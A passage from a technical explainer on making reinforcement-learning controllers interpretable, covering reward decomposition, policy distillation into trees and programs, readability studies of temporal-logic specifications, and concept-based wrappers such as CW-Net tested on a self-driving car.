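where c runs over the types. A person can then compare two actions type by type. With invented numbers for a car that brakes when it could have carried on:

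| Type of reward | Brake | Carry on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Progress | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Comfort | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Traffic rules | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | +3 |

Qing and colleagues call the list of differences a reward difference explanation. Long lists can be shortened to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 5, so the advantage of 7 in avoiding collisions is enough by itself.

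These numbers are faithful in a way that a saliency map isn't, because the policy chooses its action by comparing these totals. But they don't explain why the estimate for collisions is −8, which could be due to a pedestrian or a shadow. The estimate may also be wrong. The method can't be applied entirely after training, because training has to keep the types of reward separate. Belouadah and colleagues point out that designing such rewards is often impractical in complex environments. The method also doesn't work for a policy that learned only by imitation, because there is no reward to split.

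A program can also learn the split by itself, but then the parts have no names. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent with two parts on Seaquest, a submarine game. The researchers concluded from saliency maps that one part covered refilling oxygen and the other covered shooting sharks. When the first part controlled the submarine alone, the submarine tended to stay near the surface, which supports their interpretation better than the maps do.

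### Counterfactual states and causal graphs

A counterfactual explanation, as Saulières defines it, identifies what would have to change in the input to change the output. Olson and colleagues (2019) trained a network to generate altered game images in which the agent would choose a different action. For the braking car, the result might be the same street with the pedestrian a metre further from the kerb. Anyone with the controller can run it on the new scene to check the explanation. However, the generated scene may differ in several ways. If the light has changed too, the pair of images can't show whether the pedestrian or the light made the difference. Saulières notes that there has been relatively little work on counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning.

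Causal-graph explanations trace the consequences of an action. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) reports that Madumal and colleagues (2020) built a graph of how actions affect the environment and used it to explain individual decisions. In a graph for a car, arrows might run from braking to speed, from speed to stopping distance, and from stopping distance to the risk of a collision. The explanation for braking would then be that it lowers the car's speed, which shortens the stopping distance and so reduces the risk. The same arrows can explain why the car didn't carry on without braking, since its stopping distance would have been 25 metres with only 20 metres of road.

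The graph explains why braking was a good idea, but it describes the environment, not the network. It would give the same explanation if the car had braked for the shadow of a bridge while a pedestrian happened to be in the road.

### One action and the long run

Most of these methods explain one action at a time. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, points out that attribution may identify the features behind an action without explaining how the action serves the agent's long-term objective.

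Suppose a car stays behind a slow lorry on a motorway although the next lane is free. Reaching its exit brings a reward of 10, but the exit is 20 steps away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, the exit is now worth 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6. Overtaking would bring an immediate reward of 2 but make the car miss the exit, so the policy stays behind the lorry. A saliency map of the camera image could mark only the lorry, because the exit isn't in view yet. Reward decomposition would do better because it estimates future rewards by type, and the estimate for following the route would be higher for staying in lane. But each estimate is a sum of expected future rewards, so it can't show which later event explains the choice.

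In classical planning, a program works out a sequence of steps from a model of the task, so researchers can explain a step by linking it to the later steps it makes possible. A learned policy may have only a single estimate for each action, in which case there is no plan for an explanation to reveal.

### Clips of telling moments

Another approach is to show people longer stretches of behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, a method by Amir and Amir (2018), selects the moments when the choice of action matters most, according to the policy's own estimates. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

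I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

On an empty road, a car's controller might assign its three actions Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, which gives an importance of 0.2. Next to a merging lorry, the Q-values might be 5, 1 and −20, which gives an importance of 25, so the summary includes the lorry. Because the selection relies on the Q-values, it can miss the most dangerous moments. If the Q-values for a cyclist at dusk are as close together as those for an empty road, the summary will leave the cyclist out.

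StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues describe, tests which steps matter by replacing the controller's actions with random ones. It trains a second network to find the steps where this would barely affect the final reward, and treats the rest as critical. This can direct an investigator to the critical moments in a recording, but it doesn't explain what happened in them.

ASQ-IT lets viewers choose which clips of a controller's behaviour to watch. In its motorway simulation, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The program turns the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. The motorway version allows 30,000 different queries. In a debugging study by Amitai and colleagues, participants did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. Viewers still have to work out why the car behaved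 as it did, so they can read too much into the clips, as people do with saliency maps. The library also contains only recorded behaviour, so a search that finds no dangerous lane changes doesn't prove that the car would never make one.

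## Can a controller be written in a form people can read?

In a readable controller, the rules a person reads are the rules the machine follows, unlike in an explanation made after training. Decision trees, short programs, formulas and very small neural networks can all be readable, but only while they stay small, and a controller that is too small may control the robot badly.

### Turning a network into a tree

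A decision tree is a set of branching questions, such as whether the car ahead is less than 20 metres away, and the answers lead to an action. Trees are hard to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) tested one trial-and-error method on the cart-pole task, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree scored 104 out of 200. The paper's own method, VIPER, trains a tree to imitate a neural network that has already learned the task. The tree can then replace the network as the controller.

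VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it reaches. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each state s with a probability proportional to a weight w(s).
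4. Fit a new tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. For the Atari game Pong, the researchers used 80 rounds of 10 recorded runs each.

The tree has to be in control during step 1 because it copies the network imperfectly. Its errors lead it into states the network never reaches, just as a car trained on human driving can drift into situations that are rare in the recordings. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that this approach produced better policies than copying only the network's own runs, on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

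The weight in step 3 measures how much a wrong action could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the estimated future reward if the network stays in control, and min Q(s, a) is the estimate after the worst available action. If the network always picks the action with the highest estimate, the difference between them is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.2 on an empty road and 25 next to a merging lorry, so VIPER would sample the lorry state 125 times as often as the empty road.

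Bastani and colleagues show why counting disagreements with the network isn't enough. In their example, the network moves left along a row of positions and steps down just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at that position, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large.

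A tree can therefore perform as well as the network while choosing different actions. If the network still drives the car, the tree predicts the network's behaviour less reliably on quiet roads, because VIPER's weighting allows more disagreement there.

### How large the trees become

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
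| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Each node is either a question or a leaf, so the cart-pole tree contains only one question. The Atari Pong tree contains 384 questions, which would fill about eight pages at one per line, and the half-cheetah tree would fill nearly a hundred pages.

Retracing one of the tree's moves in Atari Pong takes at most 16 questions, because the researchers limited the depth of the trees, but understanding how the tree plays in general requires making sense of all 384 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are explainable, since a computer can always list the rules behind an action, but not interpretable, since people can't do the computation themselves.

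Much of a tree's size comes from the last small gain in performance. In Atari Pong, a tree with 127 nodes scored 20, but a perfect score of 21 took 769 nodes. Without the weighting, a perfect score took 7,967 nodes. VIPER's trees may still be larger than necessary, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Some networks also can't be approximated well by a tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the distilled policy then performs poorly.

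An automatic checker found a fault in the simplified Pong tree. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The network did not fail in this case, so the fault came from the distillation. The researchers found a region where the tree made a clearly bad move, and added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer move there. The checker then found no way for the tree to lose. To fix a network, they would probably have had to retrain it, which can change its behaviour in other situations.

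These trees do not take camera images as input. The Pong trees receive the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which other software has already extracted from the screen. A tree that tested individual pixels would be hard to interpret at any size, so a car that used a readable tree would still need another system, at present usually a neural network, to turn its camera images into distances and speeds.

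### Forty-one million leaves

Trees with a fixed action at each leaf are especially bad at copying smooth formulas. Suppose a controller adds up d inputs, each between −1 and 1:

u = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d

A person can read this formula at a glance. Suppose a tree has to match u to within an error e. Each question compares one input with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box of possible inputs. Within a box, u varies by the sum of the box's side lengths. The leaf outputs a single fixed value, which can be within e of u throughout the box only if that sum is at most 2e.

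The largest box that meets this condition has equal sides of length 2e/d, and its volume is (2e/d)^d. The inputs together fill a volume of 2^d. The tree therefore needs at least

2^d / (2e/d)^d = (d/e)^d

leaves. With e = 0.05, this is 20 leaves for one input, 1,600 for two, 216,000 for three and about 41 million for four. The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger trees, because u covers a wider range when there are more inputs. But even if the permitted error grows in proportion, to 0.2 for four inputs, the tree needs 160,000 leaves.

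Other kinds of tree need far fewer leaves. The questions in an oblique tree can use a weighted sum of inputs, such as "Is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ above 0.5?" An oblique tree needs only 80 leaves for the four-input law at e = 0.05, but each question takes more arithmetic. A tree can also have a formula at each leaf instead of a fixed value, and then one leaf is enough. Bastani and colleagues used such a tree for a version of cart-pole where the force can take any value in a range. It had one question and two formulas, and kept the pole up at every step.

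### Why one question can be enough

The cart-pole task also has four inputs: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Yet a tree with one question and two fixed actions got a perfect score. The bound does not apply because this tree only had to keep the pole up, not match a formula everywhere.

Feedback makes this easier. If the tree pushes slightly too hard, the next measurement shows the result and the tree can push the other way. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room near 20 degrees with a single temperature test, although the ideal heating power varies continuously.

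A successful controller also receives only a small part of the possible inputs. If all four inputs in the leaf example stay between −0.1 and 0.1, the minimum number of leaves falls from 41 million to 4,096. If the controller has only two actions, the tree has to get only the command's direction right, not its size.

The small tree succeeds at what the score measures, which may not be everything the designer wants. In a version of the task where the cart was supposed to stay in place, both the network and its distilled tree had perfect scores, but neither was stable in the control engineer's sense of settling at the target. The score depended only on keeping the pole from falling. To get a stable controller, the researchers distilled a classical control method instead, which produced the tree with two formulas.

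### Policies as programs and formulas

A program can combine questions, formulas and memory, so it can be much shorter than a tree. Kohler and colleagues print a policy for the mountain-car task, in which a car is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and has to rock back and forth. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the program computes three scores and picks the action with the highest one:

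push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The valley floor is near p = −0.5. If the car is moving right there at v = 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, as a person pushes a swing. A reader can't see this from any single formula and has to compare them or try some numbers.

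The same policy could be written as the single line "action = policy.predict(s)", which is shorter, but the reader learns nothing from it about how the policy chooses actions. Kohler and colleagues therefore write out all the arithmetic, which they call unfolding, before they compare policies. This is a useful precaution with any supposedly readable program, because even short, tidy code can call a neural network.

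Finding a good program is harder than fitting a tree, because there are so many possible programs and a small change to one can ruin it. Bastani and colleagues report that policies from an early method by Verma and colleagues (2018) did worse than neural networks even on cart-pole. Researchers have since begun using language models to propose the programs. The model writes a candidate from a description of the task, a simulator scores it, and the model revises it based on the score.

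Such programs can include sensible variable names and comments, which make them easier to follow but need checking. For example, a block of code with the comment "slow down for pedestrians" might respond to any object at the right-hand edge of the road, in which case the comment would be plausible but inaccurate. Unlike someone reading a network's explanation of itself, a programmer can check the comment against the code that runs.

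### Measuring performance against legibility

Kohler and colleagues made the largest comparison of readable policies so far, distilling trained networks into roughly 40,000 small policies. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, with object positions as inputs instead of pixels. The policies included linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees of various sizes, and neural networks with at most two layers of 16 neurons.

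The researchers unfolded each policy into plain Python and measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. The time is meant to reflect how hard it would be for a person to work out one action, and the size how hard it would be to read the whole policy. The study had no human participants. Time and size can differ greatly for a tree, because each action uses only one path through it. Trees were more legible than neural networks when judged by running time, but a small network could be more legible than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size.

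On the simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched the original networks. On the simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, but some did well. In the lunar-lander task, the policy could be made more legible up to a point without hurting performance, and a small neural network offered the best trade-off. In Pong, a tree offered the best trade-off, and policies needed a minimum level of legibility to succeed at all. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. However, they counted Pong as solved at 14 points, a lower standard than the 21 points Bastani and colleagues used.

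None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 input variables compared with 20 for Pong. The number of variables was also by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run. Larger trees or programs might solve Seaquest, but they would be harder to read. A street scene with thirty road users, each with a position, speed, direction and type, has even more variables.

Running time and size are crude measures of how easily a person can read a controller. A computer can multiply 0.969 by the car's position about as fast as it can compare two numbers, but a person with a pencil can't. Neither measure changes if someone replaces the name "distance to lorry" with "x17". Kohler and colleagues point out that their results agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies used models that classify things,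 whereas a controller's decisions also affect the situations it faces next.

### Nineteen neurons and a camera

Some researchers have tried to make the neural network itself small enough to understand. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a lane-keeping controller that uses 19 neurons and 253 connections to turn 32 input features into a steering command. Its design draws on research into a small worm's nervous system. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that people can identify every cell's role in any driving decision, which he called impossible for larger models.

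The small size did not seem to hurt the driving. Lechner and colleagues report that their controller was more robust than much larger networks. One of these, a standard network with memory, reproduced recorded steering best but failed to drive properly under disturbances.

With only 19 neurons, an engineer can also test claims about what each one does. Switching off each neuron in turn takes 19 experiments, and switching off every pair takes another 171. A large driving model has too many neurons to test every pair. Even with 19 neurons, the results need some interpretation, because each neuron's activity depends on what happened a moment before as well as on current inputs.

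But the 32 features come from a separate neural network that processes the camera image. TU Wien Informatics reports 75,000 trainable parameters, and the 253 connections can account for only a small share of them. Suppose the car swerves at the shadow of a bridge. An investigator could trace the swerve back through the 19 neurons to the fourteenth feature, but would then have to find out whether that feature responds to lane markings, shadows or both, which is the original problem in a smaller network. Hasani also said that the system focuses on the kerbside and the horizon, but the Atari experiments showed that such claims need to be tested. One way to deal with unnamed features is to train the network to use [concepts that people have named in advance](#).

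### Can people check what they can read?

Designers often assume that people can check a rule if they can read it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* with formal specifications, which are rules in a logical language that limit what a robot may do. They had found 25 papers from the previous decade that called such specifications interpretable, but none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

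The language in the study was signal temporal logic, or STL, which adds time limits to ordinary logic. G[0,30] means "at every moment from step 0 to step 30", and F[0,30] means "at some moment from step 0 to step 30". A robot playing capture the flag might have the specification

F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ F[20,30](at home)

which requires it to reach the flag by step 20 and to be home at some point in the last ten steps. It is easy to imagine a path that does both and avoids the opponents. But the specification also permits a path that runs straight into one, so it doesn't guarantee a win.

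Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to judge specifications like this for a game on a grid. Each person saw 30 cases chosen at random from 60, and each case had a map and a specification. They decided whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants practised beforehand with feedback and earned money for each correct answer.

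On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid", which made them right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly accepting a specification is the worse kind of error in a safety check because it lets dangerous rules through.

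People did not answer significantly better with English text or decision trees than with raw formulas, although they preferred the text. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, but all of them were short (at most 49 symbols). People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. The 13 most familiar with the subject were very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

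A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time only as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the map before they answered. They had to draw three winning paths to call a specification valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. Software told one of these two groups whether their paths met the specification.

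| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% ± 13% |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% ± 16% |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% ± 16% |

The differences between the groups were not significant, although those who drew paths took about twice as long. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that people had improved since the first study, because they had one fewer answer to choose from and the specifications were different. The bias towards "valid" was not significant this time. But in the group without feedback, people who answered wrongly about an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that met it, so they had understood the specification well enough to follow it but missed the path that would lose.

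Both studies used an abstract game, a single session and many participants with no training in logic, so they don't show how well a professional auditor would do. They also concern rules that permit many plans, whereas a decision tree gives one action for each state, and tracing that action through the tree is easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in Siu and colleagues' own study, but the comparison is rough because Greenman's participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from.

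An investigator may need to trace only one action, but an auditor has to know whether any situation leads to a dangerous one. The auditor's task is much closer to what Siu and colleagues asked, and even a readable tree with 384 questions has many places where an auditor could overlook something. Software can search for such situations, but people still have to write down what counts as dangerous. *ROVER* (2025), which tests robot policies against STL rules, expects these rules to be accessible to designers but lists ambiguous translation by human regulators as a limitation.

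One participant in the follow-up study imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and then checked whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for loopholes in this way, or recruiting lawyers and forensic accountants, who already look for them. They also propose that software could generate paths that only just satisfy a specification, so that the person checking it could judge a few concrete paths instead of imagining all of them.

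## Can a controller be made to decide through named concepts?

The lane-keeping controller with 19 neurons is hard to audit because nobody has named the 32 image features it works from. Another approach is to choose the names before training. A concept layer is a layer of a network whose units stand for concepts that people have picked, such as "close to cyclist". The network computes a score for each concept from its input x, then computes the action from those scores alone:

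c = g(x),  a = h(c)

Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model because everything that affects the action must pass through the concept scores. Training needs a label for each concept in each recorded scene, as well as the recorded action. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* uses a concept layer to predict control commands from sequences of driving scenes, and explains those commands with the same concepts.

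Only the second half of such a controller, h, is readable. If h is a weighted sum, anyone can work out how much "close to cyclist" contributed to the braking. But g is still an ordinary neural network, and how it turns a camera image into a score remains obscure. The main gain is that some counterfactual tests become easy. An investigator can change the cyclist score from 0.9 to 0 and run h again to find out whether the car would still have braked, without editing a cyclist out of a video. This test shows how the score affected the braking, but not whether the score really stands for a cyclist.

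### Wrapping a trained agent

A company with a working controller may not want to train a new one just to add a concept layer. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, kept the trained network and changed only how it arrives at an action. Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, compares the agent's internal encoding of the current situation with prototypes, which are example situations that people can recognise. It has to base its decision on this comparison. For a car, the current scene might have a similarity of 0.9 to an example of braking at a red light and 0.2 to an example of turning left. The car would brake, and the red-light example would be the explanation.

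In a user study, Kenny, Tucker and Shah found that PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanation methods or an unexplained agent. But users can't tell from a similarity score in what respect two situations are alike. If the red-light example includes the shadow of a bridge, the current scene could score as similar because of a shadow rather than a red light.

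People also have to find suitable examples. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this isn't feasible in every domain, and selects prototypes automatically. This saves labour, but people then have to guess what each prototype is an example of. The paper leaves tests on simulated driving and robot manipulation to future work.

### How CW-Net chooses a path

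Kenny and Shah then worked with engineers at Motional, a self-driving car company, on a wrapper that uses named concepts instead of examples. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues introduced this Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024). Nature published a revised version of the paper in September 2026.

The original planner compares candidate trajectories, which are paths that the car could follow from its present position. An encoder f turns each candidate τᵢ, together with the scene s, into a list of numbers zᵢ. A reward layer R then turns that list into a single score, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score:

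zᵢ = f(s, τᵢ),  rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

CW-Net freezes the encoder, which means that further training leaves its weights alone. A concept classifier g takes the place of the reward layer and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. A new reward layer h then computes the reward from the concept scores and nothing else:

cᵢ = g(zᵢ),  r′ᵢ = h(cᵢ)

The concept scores have to differ between candidates. If they described only the scene, every candidate would get the same reward and the planner would have no basis for choosing.

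Suppose there are two candidates, three concepts, and a new reward layer that is a weighted sum. With invented numbers:

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car carries on | Score if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Close to cyclist | −8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Making progress | +3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reward | | −2.3 | −1.8 |

The car stops because stopping has the higher reward, −1.8. If the score for approaching a stopped vehicle had been 0.3 instead of 0.9, carrying on would have earned 0.7 and the car would have carried on. The concept's score therefore determined which action the car took, and anyone with the table can check this.

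Training aims to make the concept scores match the labels and the final choice match the original planner's. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. One person spending ten seconds on each scene would need about 41 years without a break to label them all, so labelling at this scale takes either many people or software that applies a rule. If software does it, "close to cyclist" means whatever distance the rule specifies, which may differ from the distance a driver reading the display has in mind.

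The wrapper seems to have had little effect on driving performance. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* a difference of less than 1% in a comparison with leading driving algorithms. As with the distilled trees, planners with similar average scores can make different choices, so engineers would also have to count how often the wrapped planner and the original choose different trajectories.

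### Three stops on a test track

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track, with a safety driver behind the wheel and a display showing the concepts. They used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner, which Tomov describes as competitive but with "notable gaps". This suited the experiment, because the explanations would have had little to correct if the planner had behaved as everyone expected.

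In the first test, the car stopped near parked cars. Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the original reward layer still chooses the trajectory and the concept classifier runs beside it. The concept scores go to the display but don't affect the choice, so they are after-the-fact explanations even though they appear in real time. This test can show whether the display helps a driver understand the car, but it isn't evidence that the car decides through concepts.

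In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, so the researchers removed it, but the car still stopped. The display had identified the cause as a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was no such vehicle. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data, and that the display's explanation helped the team predict and eventually resolve the problem.

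Removing the cone was a counterfactual test, and it ruled out the driver's theory. The theory about the imaginary vehicle is harder to test this way because there is no vehicle to remove. Researchers could instead hold the stopped-vehicle score at zero and check whether the car drives on. If it did, they would know that the score caused the stop, but they would still have to find out what raised the score, which might have been a kerb, a reflection or a bend in the track.

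In the third test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver took this as a sign that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the low score.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists. The planner kept choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system overrode them. MIT News reports instead that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. An engineer would look for the fault in perception if MIT News is right, but in the planner's inputs if The Rundown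 is. Tomov also writes that the car was properly detecting the cyclist, which supports The Rundown's version.

This is the best of the three tests because the display was accurate when the car's behaviour was misleading. Someone who watched only the car would have concluded from its stops that it was safe around cyclists. The safety driver might then have waited too long to take over when the backup failed or reacted late.

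An engineer could have found the same gap without a concept layer, by reading the planner's list of inputs. But the safety driver had no such list, and engineers don't always know which item on a list to worry about. It is also unclear how much the low score had to do with this particular cyclist. A planner that receives no data about cyclists gives the classifier almost nothing to recognise them by, so the score would probably have stayed low near any cyclist.

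In the test, the car braked in front of the cyclist because of its backup system, which doesn't use concepts. So Tomov's claim in the same article, that if the car brakes, it does so because a concept triggered the braking, doesn't always hold. CW-Net's explanations cover only the planner's choice of trajectory. When another part of the car, such as a rule-based backup, overrules the planner, the concepts explain a manoeuvre that the car didn't carry out. A crash investigator would therefore need a record of which system was in control at each moment, as well as the concept scores.

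### Predicting the car's behaviour

A few encounters on a track can't show whether such explanations help people in general, so the researchers also ran online studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts, and another analysed answers from 99 people who passed attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a stricter test than a comparison with no information, because any extra information might make people pay closer attention. The researchers report that the concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events.

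The 99-person study used recordings of a human-driven car on public roads in Las Vegas, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people would predict a car that the planner controls. Participants also sat at a computer with nothing else to do, whereas a safety driver has to watch the road as well as the display. The studies don't show whether the explanations prevent crashes, which The Rundown calls an open question. Studies of other systems have tested more directly [whether explanations help people supervise a robot](#).

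### What does a concept label prove?

Both MIT News and Tomov describe CW-Net's explanations as causally faithful. This is true of the main version in one important sense. Its new reward layer receives only the concept scores, so the planner's choice can't change unless at least one score does. Saliency maps and language models that describe the car's behaviour from outside don't provide this guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to the scores. The driver reads the concepts' names, and a score can contain more or less information than its name suggests.

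Wrong labels are the simplest case. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it reports. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes have a cyclist nearby. A classifier reports 80 of them, but also reports a cyclist in 198 scenes without one. Its accuracy is about 98% and its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 29%, because 198 of its 278 reports are false. Classifiers often have low precision on rare concepts, which can be the ones that matter most in driving. CW-Net also has low precision in the validation results that Kenny and colleagues report.

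A false report can have two causes, however. The planner's encoder may have represented a vehicle that wasn't there, in which case the label correctly describes what the planner represented. The researchers interpret the stop near the cone this way. Or the encoder may have represented the road correctly and the classifier misread it. Precision can't distinguish between these cases because it compares the label only with the road. An engineer needs to know which occurred, since the first is a fault in the original planner and the second is a fault in the wrapper.

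In the second case, the wrapper would have introduced the fault. The new reward layer acts on the misread score, so the car really does brake because of it, and the explanation is faithful to the controller in the car. The original planner might have driven on. MIT News says that CW-Net works without altering the original model, which is true of the frozen encoder. But the car now chooses its path with different final layers, which researchers trained to imitate the original planner. If Motional removed the wrapper, explanations from the wrapped car would describe a different controller from the one driving, which is also the weakness of a distilled tree that isn't driving.

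The parallel version avoids this problem because the original planner stays in control, but the concepts then have no effect on the planner's decisions. Designers who want the concepts to affect those decisions have to change the controller.

### Information hidden in the scores

Even a classifier with no wrong labels could mislead, because a score between 0 and 1 holds more information than a yes or a no. In the worked example, the car stops whenever the score for approaching a stopped vehicle is above 0.8. Suppose there is a stopped vehicle ahead, and the classifier gives it 0.78 on an open road and 0.82 in the shadow of a bridge. The reward for carrying on is −1.7 on the open road and −1.9 in the shadow, compared with −1.8 for stopping, so the car stops only in the shadow.

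Both scenes contain a stopped vehicle, so both scores are correct, and a driver would take them to mean the same thing. Yet the shadow determined whether the car stopped. Researchers call this concept leakage, because a concept's score carries information about something else into the decision.

Training a wrapper to imitate another planner can encourage leakage. The original reward layer could use everything in zᵢ, including scene properties that no concept covers. If the original planner was sensitive to shadows, a new reward layer can copy it more closely by exploiting small differences in the concept scores that correlate with shadows. The concept labels do little to prevent this, because they only require the score to be high when there is a stopped vehicle. Good driving results therefore don't rule out leakage, and if the concepts leave out a lot that matters for driving, an almost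 perfect copy of the original planner should make an auditor suspicious.

An auditor with access to the planner could look for leakage directly. The auditor could round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the new reward layer and count how many of the car's choices change. In the example, rounding makes the two scenes identical, and the car stops in both. The auditor could also train a small model to detect shadows from the concept scores alone. If this model detects them better than one given only the correct yes-or-no labels, the scores contain extra information about shadows. This second check doesn't show whether the planner uses that information.

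Rounding is also a possible remedy, but it discards useful information, such as how certain the classifier is, and might make the driving worse. Even with rounding, ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and a network could use an odd combination as a code for something that none of the ten names describes.

### A fixed vocabulary

The researchers present CW-Net as a proof of concept. They tested it in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner, according to The Rundown, which cites their project page. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, a serious limit for an operator with a second or two to act. The researchers also warn that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting drivers. The cyclist test suggests a more realistic use, in which the driver notices over several encounters that a score is too low and slows down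 before the next encounter.

MIT News mentions more concepts and other training methods for future versions. More concepts would help in some cases, because a concept layer can only show the concepts its designers chose. If a planner brakes for bridge shadows but has no concept for them, the shadows have to affect its decision through another concept, and the display might show "approaching stopped vehicle". But every new concept needs labels and gives the driver more to read, and the designers would have to think of shadows before they knew that the car braked for them. Searching a trained network for [features without choosing their names first](#) requires less foresight, but then someone has to work out what each feature means.

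## Does a robot's stated reasoning cause its actions?

Some vision-language-action models write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they output a movement. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Unlike a concept layer, it has an open vocabulary, so it could mention the shadow of a bridge even if no designer had thought of shadows. But most of these models can also choose a movement without relying on the text, whereas a concept layer makes the decision depend on the concept scores.

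### How the images can bypass the text

The model starts with an input x, which contains the camera images, the robot's recent motion and any instruction. It writes the trace c one token at a time, and then computes the action a from the trace and the input together:

c ~ p(c | x),  a ~ p(a | c, x)

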